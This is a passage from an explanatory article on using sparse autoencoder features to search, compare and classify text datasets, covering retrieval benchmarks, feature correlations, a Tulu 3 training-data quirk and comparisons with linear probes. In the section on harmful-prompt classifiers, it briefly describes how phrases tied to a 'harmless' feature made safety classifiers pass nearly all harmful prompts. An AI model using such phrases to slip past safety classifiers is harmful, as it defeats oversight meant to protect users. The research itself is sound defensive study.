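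Jiang and colleagues extend this idea to unstated properties of a text. The Sinopec text explicitly describes Pecten as a subsidiary, but a chatbot that hedges every claim rarely says that it is hedging, and a story can address its reader without using the words "fourth wall". People who study chatbots often need to find texts like these, such as all the answers in which a model flatters the user.

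### From a query to weighted features

The reader model is again Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, and 61,521 of the 65,536 features came with labels. The system uses dense embeddings to find the labels closest to the query. Such embeddings confuse a loop with a text about loops, but they work here because the query and the labels are both descriptions. The features with the matching labels then link the description to instances, which are the texts on which those features are active.

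A language model can then discard irrelevant features and rank the rest. Its prompt defines a relevant feature as one likely to appear in a text that matches the query. This definition matters because a label such as "requests for short answers" is worded similarly to "the answer is short" but describes a different text. Skipping this step reduces the cost but makes the results slightly worse.

Finally, the system gives every text d a score, which is a weighted sum of feature strengths:

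score(d) = Σ_i w_i a_i(d)

Here a_i(d) is the highest strength of feature i on any token of the text, and w_i is the feature's weight. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly the weight is spread over the selected features. A common way to compute weights with a temperature is the softmax, which turns relevance scores r_i into shares that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(r_j / T)

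In this invented example, the query is "the response is repetitive" and the system has selected three features: one for output loops (relevance 0.8), one for repeated list items (0.7) and one for loops in computer code (0.6). The corpus contains a looping French text, a recipe that lists the same ingredients repeatedly, and a programming tutorial, which isn't repetitive.

| | Output loops | Repeated list items | Loops in code | Score at T = 0.01 | Score at T = 0.2 | Score at T = 1.5 |
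|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at T = 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | | | |
| French text, strengths | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.84 | 2.11 |
| Recipe, strengths | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Tutorial, strengths | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.05 |

At T = 0.01, almost all the weight goes to the output-loop feature, which doesn't detect the recipe's repetition, so the recipe ranks below the tutorial. At T = 1.5, the three weights are nearly equal, and an irrelevant feature raises the tutorial's score above the recipe's. Only the middle setting ranks both repetitive texts above the tutorial.

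In the real experiment, T = 0.01 gave poor results on every dataset. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to narrow, imprecise labels, which mean that one feature seldom covers a whole query. T = 0.2 worked best on average, but higher values worked better for chatbot responses and for the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

### The benchmark

No standard test existed for queries like these, so Jiang and colleagues built one. It has six datasets of 10,000 texts each: user prompts and chatbot responses from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before it answers, texts from the Pile, biology abstracts, and short stories from Reddit.

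The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries by hand for each dataset, for properties that someone working with the data might care about. One query searches the prompts for attempts to get around a model's safety filters. Others search for reasoning traces in which the model admits it lacks information, abstracts that report a negative result, and stories that stay light-hearted during dark events. Researchers who know an SAE well might favor properties it covers, so queries from outside users could be a harder test.

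A language model then judged whether each query applied to each text, answering 1 or 0. With 60,000 texts and 30 to 50 queries per text, this required 1.8 to 3 million judgements, too many to make by hand. These judgements make it possible to count the relevant texts that a search missed. But the scores are only as accurate as the model's judgements, and whether a model can replace human judges is a separate question.

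Jiang and colleagues compared the features with six baselines. Three of them embed the query as it stands:

- OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which measures similarity of meaning.
- Google's gemini-embedding-001, in the mode intended for search.
- Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also accepts an instruction. They told it to retrieve texts with the property in the query.

The other three baselines first have a language model expand the query. For BM25, the model lists keywords or phrases that texts with the property are likely to contain. For a second version of the OpenAI and Gemini searches, it writes short example phrases that show the property, and the system searches with each phrase separately and merges the rankings. This is a serious attempt to avoid returning texts that are only about loops, since it looks for texts that resemble examples of the property rather than its description.

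### The scores

The OpenAI embeddings with example phrases were the strongest baseline. The table compares the MAP of this baseline, the features, and a combination of the two rankings. The last row averages the results across datasets, giving each dataset equal weight.

| Dataset | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
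| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |
| Average | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.492 |

In Jiang and colleagues' table, features beat dense embeddings on reasoning traces, short stories and chatbot responses, tie with them on the Pile and biology abstracts, and lose to them on user prompts. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, which says that features "outperform dense embeddings on property-based retrieval".

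Some of these gaps may be due to chance. On individual queries, the difference between the two methods ranges from a gain of 0.575 for features to a loss of 0.609. If its standard deviation is around 0.25, which seems plausible given those extremes, the average over 40 queries has a standard error of about 0.04. The lead on responses (0.045) and the loss on prompts (0.051) are not much larger than this standard error. The leads on reasoning traces (0.076) and stories (0.062) are more convincing.

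Comparing rows is also risky. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of relevant texts, so every method scores high on a property found in half the texts. Biology abstracts may have higher scores than reasoning traces only because their queries apply to more texts. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues correct for this by computing (AP − f)/(1 − f), where f is the share of relevant texts, but they don't correct the retrieval scores.

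Combining the methods gave a larger improvement than replacing one with the other. It raised the average by 0.054 over features alone and by 0.077 over embeddings alone. The combination uses reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and gives each text the sum of 1/(k + rank) over the two lists, where k is a constant, often 60. With k = 60, a text ranked 20th and 30th gets 1/80 + 1/90 ≈ 0.024, more than a text ranked 3rd and 200th, which gets 1/63 + 1/260 ≈ 0.020. Fusion therefore favours texts that both methods rank fairly high. On reasoning traces, where the embeddings were weak, fusion did slightly worse than features alone.

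Another of their experiments helps explain why the combination works. They trained classifiers to predict, from the embedding of a chatbot response, which features were active on it. Some features were harder to predict than others, even when they were active about equally often. The hard ones, which included features for references to web addresses and command-line options, did not seem to have worse labels, so they probably capture something real about the text that the embedding leaves out.

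Features have less of an advantage when the user wants only a few good examples. Averaged over the six datasets, 76% of the first ten results from features were relevant, compared with 73% from the embeddings. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model reorder the first 50 results of each method, both averages rose to 86%. Combining the two methods gave 89%. These later figures are probably too high, because the team used mainly one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for its language-model tasks, and a model's judgements are likely to match each other. Still, someone who plans to reorder the results has little reason to prefer features alone to embeddings with example phrases.

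### Texts about loops and texts that loop

The method works best on a query for responses that are repetitive, seem stuck in a loop or repeat the same things several times. For this query, the plain OpenAI embeddings ranked a text about corrupted context memory first, followed by a comparison of two models with similar capabilities and a text about a "recurrent feature". All three relate to models and repetition, but none of the quoted passages shows a model looping.

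Example phrases didn't solve the problem. The language model wrote suitable ones, such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times, but the search returned "Grass is green", which is similar but has no repetition. The next result was a short list of words in which "apple" occurs twice. Evidently, repeating a sentence doesn't change its embedding much.

The SAE had at least three features whose labels describe a model stuck in a repetitive loop, probably because it was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations in which such failures occur. Searching with features returned the French text and a recipe that kept listing the same diced tomato, diced onion, garlic and cilantro. The two texts share no subject, and neither mentions loops or models. Average precision was 0.532 with features, up from 0.129 with the embeddings.

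This query had one of the three largest gains for the chatbot responses. Jiang and colleagues also list the three largest losses for each dataset. The table shows four gains followed by four losses.

| Property sought | Label of the top feature | Embeddings with phrases | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is repetitive | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.129 | 0.532 |
| Prompt mixes languages | User's turn to speak in multi-language conversations | 0.235 | 0.810 |
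| Text has a question-and-answer format | Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Reasoning considers an edge case | Alternative scenarios and edge cases that need consideration | 0.481 | 0.764 |
| Response is brief | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Prompt asks for a fictional story | The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant | 0.719 | 0.110 |
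| Prompt asks philosophical questions | Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed | 0.577 | 0.114 |
| Abstract reports negative results | Acknowledgment of limitations, failures, or falling short of expectations | 0.175 | 0.049 |

The gains are mostly for properties of form, such as repetition, mixed languages, layout, or a step in an argument. Texts that share one of these properties can be about anything, so an embedding has little to match. Several of the losses are for properties that are close to topics. Requests for stories or jokes tend to use the same few words, and philosophical questions share a vocabulary, so example phrases find them easily.

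The query for brief responses went wrong in the same way as embeddings did on loops. Its top feature responds to requests for brevity, which brief answers don't usually contain. Taking the maximum over tokens also works poorly for brevity because no single token makes a text short, whereas a feature can mark the place where a text switches language.

The top feature for the story query is too broad. Its label covers any request for creative writing, which would include poems and song lyrics. The poor result for the philosophy query is harder to explain. The label of its top feature almost restates the query, so a searcher who saw only the label would have expected a good result, but average precision was only 0.114. Either the label is inaccurate, or the other features in the weighted sum brought in the wrong texts.

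### Queries that the features cannot express

A user can type any query, but the system can answer it only with features the SAE has. If none fits, the system uses those with the closest labels and still returns a ranked list, without indicating that a matching feature is missing. In a different experiment, Jiang and colleagues planted Croatian texts in a corpus and analysed it with a smaller SAE of about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. None of the SAE's labels contained "Croatian" or even "Slavic".

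Jiang and colleagues ran the retrieval benchmark with several SAEs for two Gemma models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. Scores rose with model size and with the number of features, but the number of features mattered more. With about 16,000 features each, the two models did about equally well. A user choosing between published SAEs may therefore gain more from a larger set of features than from a larger reader model.

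Some concepts can also be missing because somebody removed them. The Llama SAE lacks labels for 4,015 of its features, about 6%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features, as it had said it did, but they did not test how the removal affected the scores. If they are right, the missing labels are for hate speech, abuse and similar content, which people who filter chat logs are especially likely to look for.

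The benchmark contains queries of this kind, including one for sexually explicit content in the Pile, on which features scored 0.063 and embeddings scored 0.436. The system could still match this query to a feature labelled "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages". The removal of related features may have contributed to the low score, and so may the label, which covers stories but not the other kinds of explicit text in the Pile. Features lost to embeddings by even more on the story and philosophy queries, and removing harmful features could hardly explain those losses.

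A weighted sum also limits what users can search for. The query for stories that stay cheerful amid dark events requires both cheerfulness and darkness, but the sum adds their strengths, so a very dark story with no cheer can outscore one with a moderate amount of each. Excluding a property, as in "gives medical advice without a disclaimer", would need a negative weight or a separate filter. Users could add such a rule by hand because the features are visible. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that users can change the ranking of features themselves if they don't trust the language model's choice.

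Users can also change the SAE. The team published its code as a package, *interp_embed*, which accepts Goodfire's SAEs and others available through SAELens, a library of SAE tools. But switching SAEs requires processing the whole corpus again, because feature strengths from one SAE can't be reused for another.

### Training data, labels and settings

Jiang and colleagues observe that features work better on chatbot responses, reasoning traces and the Pile, which they say resemble the chats used to train the SAE. The scores against the strongest baseline only partly fit this pattern. Features had no lead on the Pile, much of which comes from sources such as Wikipedia and is unlike chat. They did worse than the baseline on user prompts, even though every training chat includes them, and had their second-largest lead on Reddit stories.

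Relabelling provides better evidence that the choice of data matters. Jiang and colleagues kept the features the same but rewrote all their labels using example texts from the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Scores improved on datasets similar to these two sources. The original labels must therefore have limited the search's performance, and some of the apparent effect of the SAE's training data may come from the data used for labelling. That would help users, because relabelling features costs much less than training a new SAE.

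In another of their tests, the accuracy of the labels depended less on the data. They sampled 100 features and had a language model decide which texts in three collections fitted each feature's original label. These decisions matched where the features were active about equally well for the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's chat responses. But they sampled only features active on more than 10% of the texts. A search for an unusual property depends on much rarer features, whose labels could carry over less well to new kinds of text.

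Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature, and the number of example phrases for the embeddings, by taking the values with the best average score on the benchmark itself. This makes the reported scores too high for both methods in the main comparison, though probably only slightly, because each method had only one value to choose and used it for all six datasets. The three embedding baselines without example phrases had nothing to tune, so they don't have this bias.

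The temperature is a more practical problem for someone applying the method to new data, because results depend heavily on it and the best value differs between datasets. Without relevance judgements, a user can't tell which value is best. Judging a few hundred texts for a handful of typical queries would give a rough idea, but it would remove some of the convenience that makes searching by labels attractive.

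All the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of Goodfire's service. This excludes many texts that researchers would most like to search, such as long reasoning traces and records of AI agents at work. Features could do better on longer texts, because a single vector may lose a trait that appears in only one paragraph, but longer texts also contain more stray tokens for the maximum to pick up. The benchmark doesn't show which effect is larger.

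Jiang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and expect better SAEs and better ways of combining features to improve the results. They acknowledge that retrieval with features still takes more compute than retrieval with dense embeddings. They also describe feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some texts because a more specific feature activates instead. Better labels would not fix this problem. For example, a general repetition feature might miss repeated recipes if the SAE had a separate feature for those. The general feature's label would be accurate for every text it returned, but the system would find the recipes only if it also selected the narrower feature.

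## Searching a dataset without a query

Searching by property requires someone to name the property. People who check training data or chatbot logs often can't do this, because they don't know what is wrong with the data, or whether anything is. Features can help because running the reader model over a corpus records every feature active on each text, including those nobody asked about. Counting these features can point to a pattern, and the searcher can then retrieve and read the texts that show it.

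Jiang and colleagues count how often each feature is active in two datasets and compare the results. They also count how often two features are active on the same texts, to find pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict.

### Comparing two datasets

A feature's frequency is the share of texts in which it is active on at least one token. If a feature for tables is active in 450 of 1,000 answers from one chatbot and 100 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 35 percentage points. The method calculates this difference for every feature and ranks the features by it, largest first. With more than two datasets, it takes the feature's frequency in the target dataset and subtracts the highest frequency among the others, so a feature ranks high only if it is much more common in the target dataset than in every other one.

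Jiang and colleagues first tested this on datasets whose differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and chatbot answers in a particular tone with ordinary answers. GPT-5 then rated how well the labels of the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one. The features averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence. These descriptions scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones. For differences this obvious, asking a language model works about as well or better.

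Some of the top labels were also misleading. Each answer in the "organized" tone was a list of questions and answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by the same team, reports that one of the tone's top three features was labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". The feature was probably responding to the "Q" before each question, which a user would discover only by reading the texts.

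The team then compared three chatbots with nine other recent models on 1,000 chat prompts. They relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses about each chatbot. A language model prompted as a judge checked every answer for each hypothesised property. In one baseline, a language model compared the answers prompt by prompt, and the team clustered the differences it listed. The table gives the largest difference from each method, in percentage points above the next-highest model.

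| Chatbot | From features | From a language model with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help or interaction, +46.3 | Invites further interaction, +46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables, +38.1 | Presents information in tables, +34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with an eager phrase such as "Of course!", +50.9 | Opens with a conversational or appreciative remark, +13.1 |

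The two methods agree on Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B. On Gemini, the features led to a more specific hypothesis with a much larger difference. The features also showed that Grok-4 asks for more context far more often than the other models (+45.6). For example, one prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton, but its final question was how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket, gave answers for three possible readings, and asked for more details if none of them was right.

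Across all hypotheses, those from features had a larger average frequency difference than those from language models. This comparison favours features, because the method selects them by frequency difference, which is also what the score measures. Jiang and colleagues also count a hypothesis as valid if the difference exceeds one point, which could easily happen by chance with 1,000 answers.

The clearer advantage of using features is that it takes fewer tokens. Generating hypotheses for all three chatbots took 3.5 million tokens with features and over 25 million with either language-model baseline, because every comparison can reuse the stored feature strengths. The gap was smaller with only two models to compare (0.7 million against 1.3 to 1.7 million).

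The same counts can show trends. Jiang and colleagues looked for features that became more frequent with each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs became more common. So did offers of a personalised follow-up at the end of an answer, which began with GPT-4.1.

Two models can also differ in which texts they predict well. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) trained an SAE on word embeddings combined with the probabilities that two models gave each word, then kept the features on which those probabilities differed substantially. For example, larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings, a difference that an average over the corpus would not reveal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the features, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded inaccurate labels by hand.

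### Finding features that occur together

Two features may occur together because of a bias or an oddity in the data, as when all the French examples in a training set contain emojis. To find such pairs, Jiang and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Let p(i) and p(j) be the shares of texts on which features i and j are active, and p(i, j) the share on which both are. If the features are unrelated, p(i, j) should be close to p(i)p(j). Pointwise mutual information measures the departure from this:

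PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

This is zero for unrelated features, but its maximum depends on how rare they are, which makes it hard to compare pairs. The normalized version divides by that maximum:

NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) / (−log p(i, j))

NPMI is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. It approaches −1 if they never occur together.

In an invented corpus of 1,000 texts, suppose a feature for Croatian is active on 12 texts and a feature for emojis on 20.

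| | Emoji feature active | Emoji feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian feature active | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Croatian feature inactive | 10 | 978 | 988 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The features would overlap on 0.012 × 0.020 × 1,000 = 0.24 texts by chance, but they overlap on 10, about 42 times as many. PMI is therefore ln(41.7) ≈ 3.73, and dividing by −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61 gives an NPMI of 0.81. Two common features might be active on 400 and 300 texts, and together on 180. That is 60 more than the 120 that would be expected by chance, but NPMI is only 0.24. The measure therefore favours rare features that nearly always occur together.

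Very rare features are a problem. If two features are each active on only one text, and by chance it is the same text, their NPMI is 1, the maximum. With about two billion possible pairs, there will be many such coincidences, so the team excludes very rare features, as well as very common ones.

Most of the remaining pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". To find surprising ones, Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. They also have a language model discard labels about grammar or formatting. This filter depends on the labels, so if two features respond to the same thing and one has a bad label, the pair will look like a surprising correlation. A pair can also look surprising because a single token activates both features. The earlier post says a person therefore has to inspect the top pairs and their texts.

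### Tests with planted correlations

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues mixed ten texts with a planted correlation into 990 texts from the Pile. They ran separate tests with Croatian texts full of emojis, slang discussions of baseball rules, and conservative opinions on economics written in an academic style. The last set contained two correlations, because economics occurred with both the academic style and the conservative views. For every planted correlation, the method's candidates included relevant feature pairs. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found the planted ones only sometimes, and its answers changed when the team shuffled the texts.

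They repeated the test on 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted. Some of the candidate pairs were relevant even at 0.1%, and the share of relevant pairs grew as the number of planted texts increased. The language model read the corpus in ten batches of 1,000 texts and could suggest up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows how many batches produced a correlation related to the planted one.

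| Planted correlation | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The language model did well when the pattern was common enough. At 0.5% and 1%, it found each of the four planted correlations in at least one batch, so someone who read all of its suggestions, at most 100, would have seen every correlation. It found the baseball slang in every batch at 1%. At 0.2%, it missed three of the four correlations.

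The test was also easier for the features than for the language model in one respect. Jiang and colleagues searched the candidate pairs for keywords related to what they had planted. For the Croatian texts, they counted a pair if one label contained "Russian" or "Slavic" and the other mentioned emojis or emoticons. Relevant pairs were therefore on the list, but someone who didn't know about the planted texts would have to notice them among the other candidates. The language model had to choose its ten best suggestions per batch without knowing what had been planted.

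For a test on real data, the researchers used 5,000 texts from the Pile and 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset. They relabelled the features in each candidate pair, had an LLM judge which texts in a sample fitted the new labels, and recalculated NPMI from those judgments. The values were generally higher than for pairs suggested by a language model or by a topic model, a standard tool for grouping words that often occur together.

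In CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features. The texts containing both were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a major source of the Pile. The language model also identified this pattern, and its suggestion had an NPMI of about 0.83.

NPMI is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "most offensive comments mention religion" from "most comments that mention religion are offensive". The second claim would be much more worrying for anyone training a toxicity filter on the comments. To tell them apart, the searcher has to compare the conditional shares p(i, j)/p(i) and p(i, j)/p(j).

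### A phrase Tulu 3 learned from its training data

Jiang and colleagues also used correlations to find an unexpected behavior in Tulu 3, an open chatbot made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on prompt-answer pairs. They computed NPMI between prompt features and answer features in 10,000 of these pairs. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the answers.

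The labels alone didn't show why mathematics was correlated with hope. When the researchers read the pairs, they saw that answers to mathematics problems often contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline, which had processed the same data in batches, did not find this correlation. According to the paper that introduced Tulu 3, its developers had used a language model to write training examples and had asked for an answer format that included the sentence.

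This was only a fact about the data, since a model doesn't necessarily learn every pattern in its training set. Jiang and colleagues compared parts of the dataset to find what distinguished the prompts whose answers contained the phrase. They identified five properties of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, including having several parts and involving a character, as many school problems do.

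They then generated new math and coding problems to vary these features separately. Some problems had two or three numbered parts, and others had only one. Some had a named character, some an unnamed one, and some none. The team gave the problems to Tulu 3 and counted how often it produced the phrase.

Tulu 3 had learned to write "I hope it is correct", especially in response to problems with several parts and a character. The pattern partly carried over to coding problems, where it was less common if the problem had a single part and no character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chatbot version of the same base model, never produced the phrase. The training data is therefore a very likely cause, although retraining Tulu 3 on data without the phrase would test this more directly.

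Features helped here mainly by leading the researchers to the right texts. Once they had the exact sentence, an ordinary text search could find every other occurrence. Counting repeated phrases might also have found the sentence without features, but Jiang and colleagues don't report that comparison. A habit without fixed wording, such as flattery, would be a better test of what features add.

### Features that predict an outcome

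Texts in a dataset often come with an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and researchers want to know which properties of the text predict it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes a method for this called HypotheSAEs. The method trains an SAE on dense embeddings of the texts and selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then turns each feature into a hypothesis in words, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

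For the selection, they use the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. If y holds the outcomes and Z the feature strengths for N texts, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ Σ |β_j|

The features whose coefficients stay above or below zero are the candidates, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them.

A feature may predict clicks well while its description does not, because the description might fit different texts. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for outcomes between 0 and 1. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

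S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / min(share of texts without the described property, share of texts on which the feature is inactive)

Here m is the smaller of the feature's precision and recall, counting a text as relevant if the description applies to it. Suppose a headline with the feature is 30 percentage points more likely to be popular than one without it, and the feature and the description each apply to 5% of headlines. If m is 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.11, so headlines that fit the description must be at least 19 points more likely to be popular than those that don't. If m is 0.6, δ is 0.42 and the formula guarantees nothing. The description may still be predictive, but the only way to know is to test it on the texts.

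Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Some were unsurprising, such as that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration and that good reviews mention plans to return. The researchers say others were new, even though earlier studies had analysed the headlines and speeches in detail. HypotheSAEs was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

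Peng and colleagues add that raters found these hypotheses more helpful than those from the other methods. This is useful evidence because a statistically significant hypothesis can still be too obvious or vague to be worth having. But a helpfulness rating doesn't show that a feature's description fits the texts that activate it.

Testing thousands of features also produces false findings. If 3,000 features were unrelated to clicks, about 150 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE features with statistical methods for testing many hypotheses together. A real correlation can also mislead if it holds in some groups and reverses in others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for conditions the researcher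 specifies, such as the policy area or period of a speech.

Movva and others later used SAEs to study human preference data, in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers train chatbots on these choices, so an unwanted preference in the data can affect how a chatbot behaves. Peng and colleagues report that toxic answers won surprisingly often and that answers emphasising environmental sustainability tended to lose. A toxic answer may win because the prompt asked for one and the other answer refused, so these results don't necessarily mean that people like toxicity or dislike sustainability. This work tries to predict the human choices, and doesn't use them to check whether the feature descriptions are right.

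### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues, who include the researchers behind HypotheSAEs, use results like these to defend SAEs. In a series of tests, simpler methods had done better than SAEs at detecting a given concept or making a model write about it, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that these tests concern only known concepts, which the researcher names at the start, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown ones.

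"Unknown" here means that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. Someone studying headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks. The other main example comes from research on how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the next line. The researchers didn't need to guess beforehand that the model planned its rhymes.

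The argument for using SAEs for discovery has three parts. First, an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so a classifier that uses the activations directly has an advantage when the concept is known. Second, that classifier needs a concept to look for, while an SAE supplies a long list of candidates that the researcher can filter. Third, errors matter less in discovery. If a feature for surprise misses half the headlines that express surprise, a filter based on it will miss them too. But a researcher who has used the feature to find a hypothesis can have a language model label surprise in all the headlines, then test the hypothesis on those labels.

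The third part catches false alarms but not omissions. A concept that has no feature, or whose feature is active on too few of the relevant texts, never becomes a hypothesis, so nobody checks it. The 16,000-feature SAE that lacked a label for Croatian recovered none of the planted correlations, and Jiang and colleagues knew this only because they had planted them.

It is also unclear whether the difference in results comes from the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Tests on known concepts have labelled answers and strong competing methods, while discovery is harder to score and has fewer established methods to compare against. Language models can also suggest unknown concepts, and they matched or beat features on film genres, Grok-4's habits and the more common baseball slang. Jiang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for its low cost, so a stronger model might have found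 more.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts, and cite some recent successes. They acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, in which case an advantage in discovering unknown ones would be little reason to work on SAEs. The best evidence for that advantage so far comes from patterns that are rare but spread across a large corpus. A language model given 1,000 texts at a time may get only one or two examples in each batch, but counting features adds up the examples from the whole corpus.

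## Flagging known content: features against trained probes

Often the searcher already knows the concept and has examples of it. For instance, a company that wants to flag harmful requests in its chat logs can collect several hundred harmful and harmless requests and train a linear probe on them. Features may then not be worth the extra work. Several teams have compared the two methods since 2024, and probes have usually performed better.

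### How a probe differs from a feature

A linear probe gives a text with activation x the score

s = θ · x + b

where θ holds one weight for each number in the activation. The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses θ and b to minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the labelled texts, with y = 1 if the text has the concept and y = 0 if it doesn't. It is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probability. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

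A feature works much like a linear probe whose weights, a row of the encoder, were learned without labels. Other methods fall between features and trained probes and use the labelled examples to different degrees.

| Method | What the labelled examples determine |
|---|---|
| Feature chosen by its label | Nothing |
| Feature chosen by example | Which feature to use |
| Classifier on features | Which features to use, and a weight for each |
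| Difference in means | A direction, from the average negative activation to the average positive one |
| Linear probe | A weight for every number in the activation |

Most of the comparisons report the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive text above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so a classifier with a high AUC can still have poor precision, meaning that few of the texts it flags are relevant. For example, if 100 of 10,000 texts are relevant, a classifier that catches 90% of relevant texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others returns 90 relevant texts and 495 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 15%.

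### Anthropic's classifiers for harmful prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They compared logistic regression on features with logistic regression on raw activations, in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

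Three details made a large difference to the features' performance. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt worked better on synthetic prompts than using only the last token. Training the SAE on extra biology text helped on most test sets. Finally, the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier had to either all include tags marking the user's and the assistant's turns or all leave them out.

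With maximum pooling, features beat raw activations on every synthetic test set. The gap was widest on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where features had an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. But the training prompts were synthetic too. On a test set that Bricken and colleagues call "human", using the last token worked better than maximum pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than features. They weren't sure why, but they suggest that maximum pooling may give the classifier more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic data, because it produces about 100 times as many active features per prompt. The "human" result is probably more relevant to flagging messages from real users.

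The team found such a quirk in a feature that responds to instructions about academic formatting. The feature counted strongly towards "harmless" because such instructions happened to appear mostly in the harmless training prompts. When the team added phrases that activate this feature to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases picked by looking at the raw activations had far less effect. Reading the features therefore also exposed a weakness in the raw-activation classifier.

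### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and some were hard, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used the last-token activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For the feature classifiers, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on raw activations.

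With so many methods, one will beat the rest on some datasets by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score, then checked whether adding feature classifiers to the options raised the practitioner's test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose features on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly.

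The researchers had expected features to help under harder conditions, and tried four of them:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
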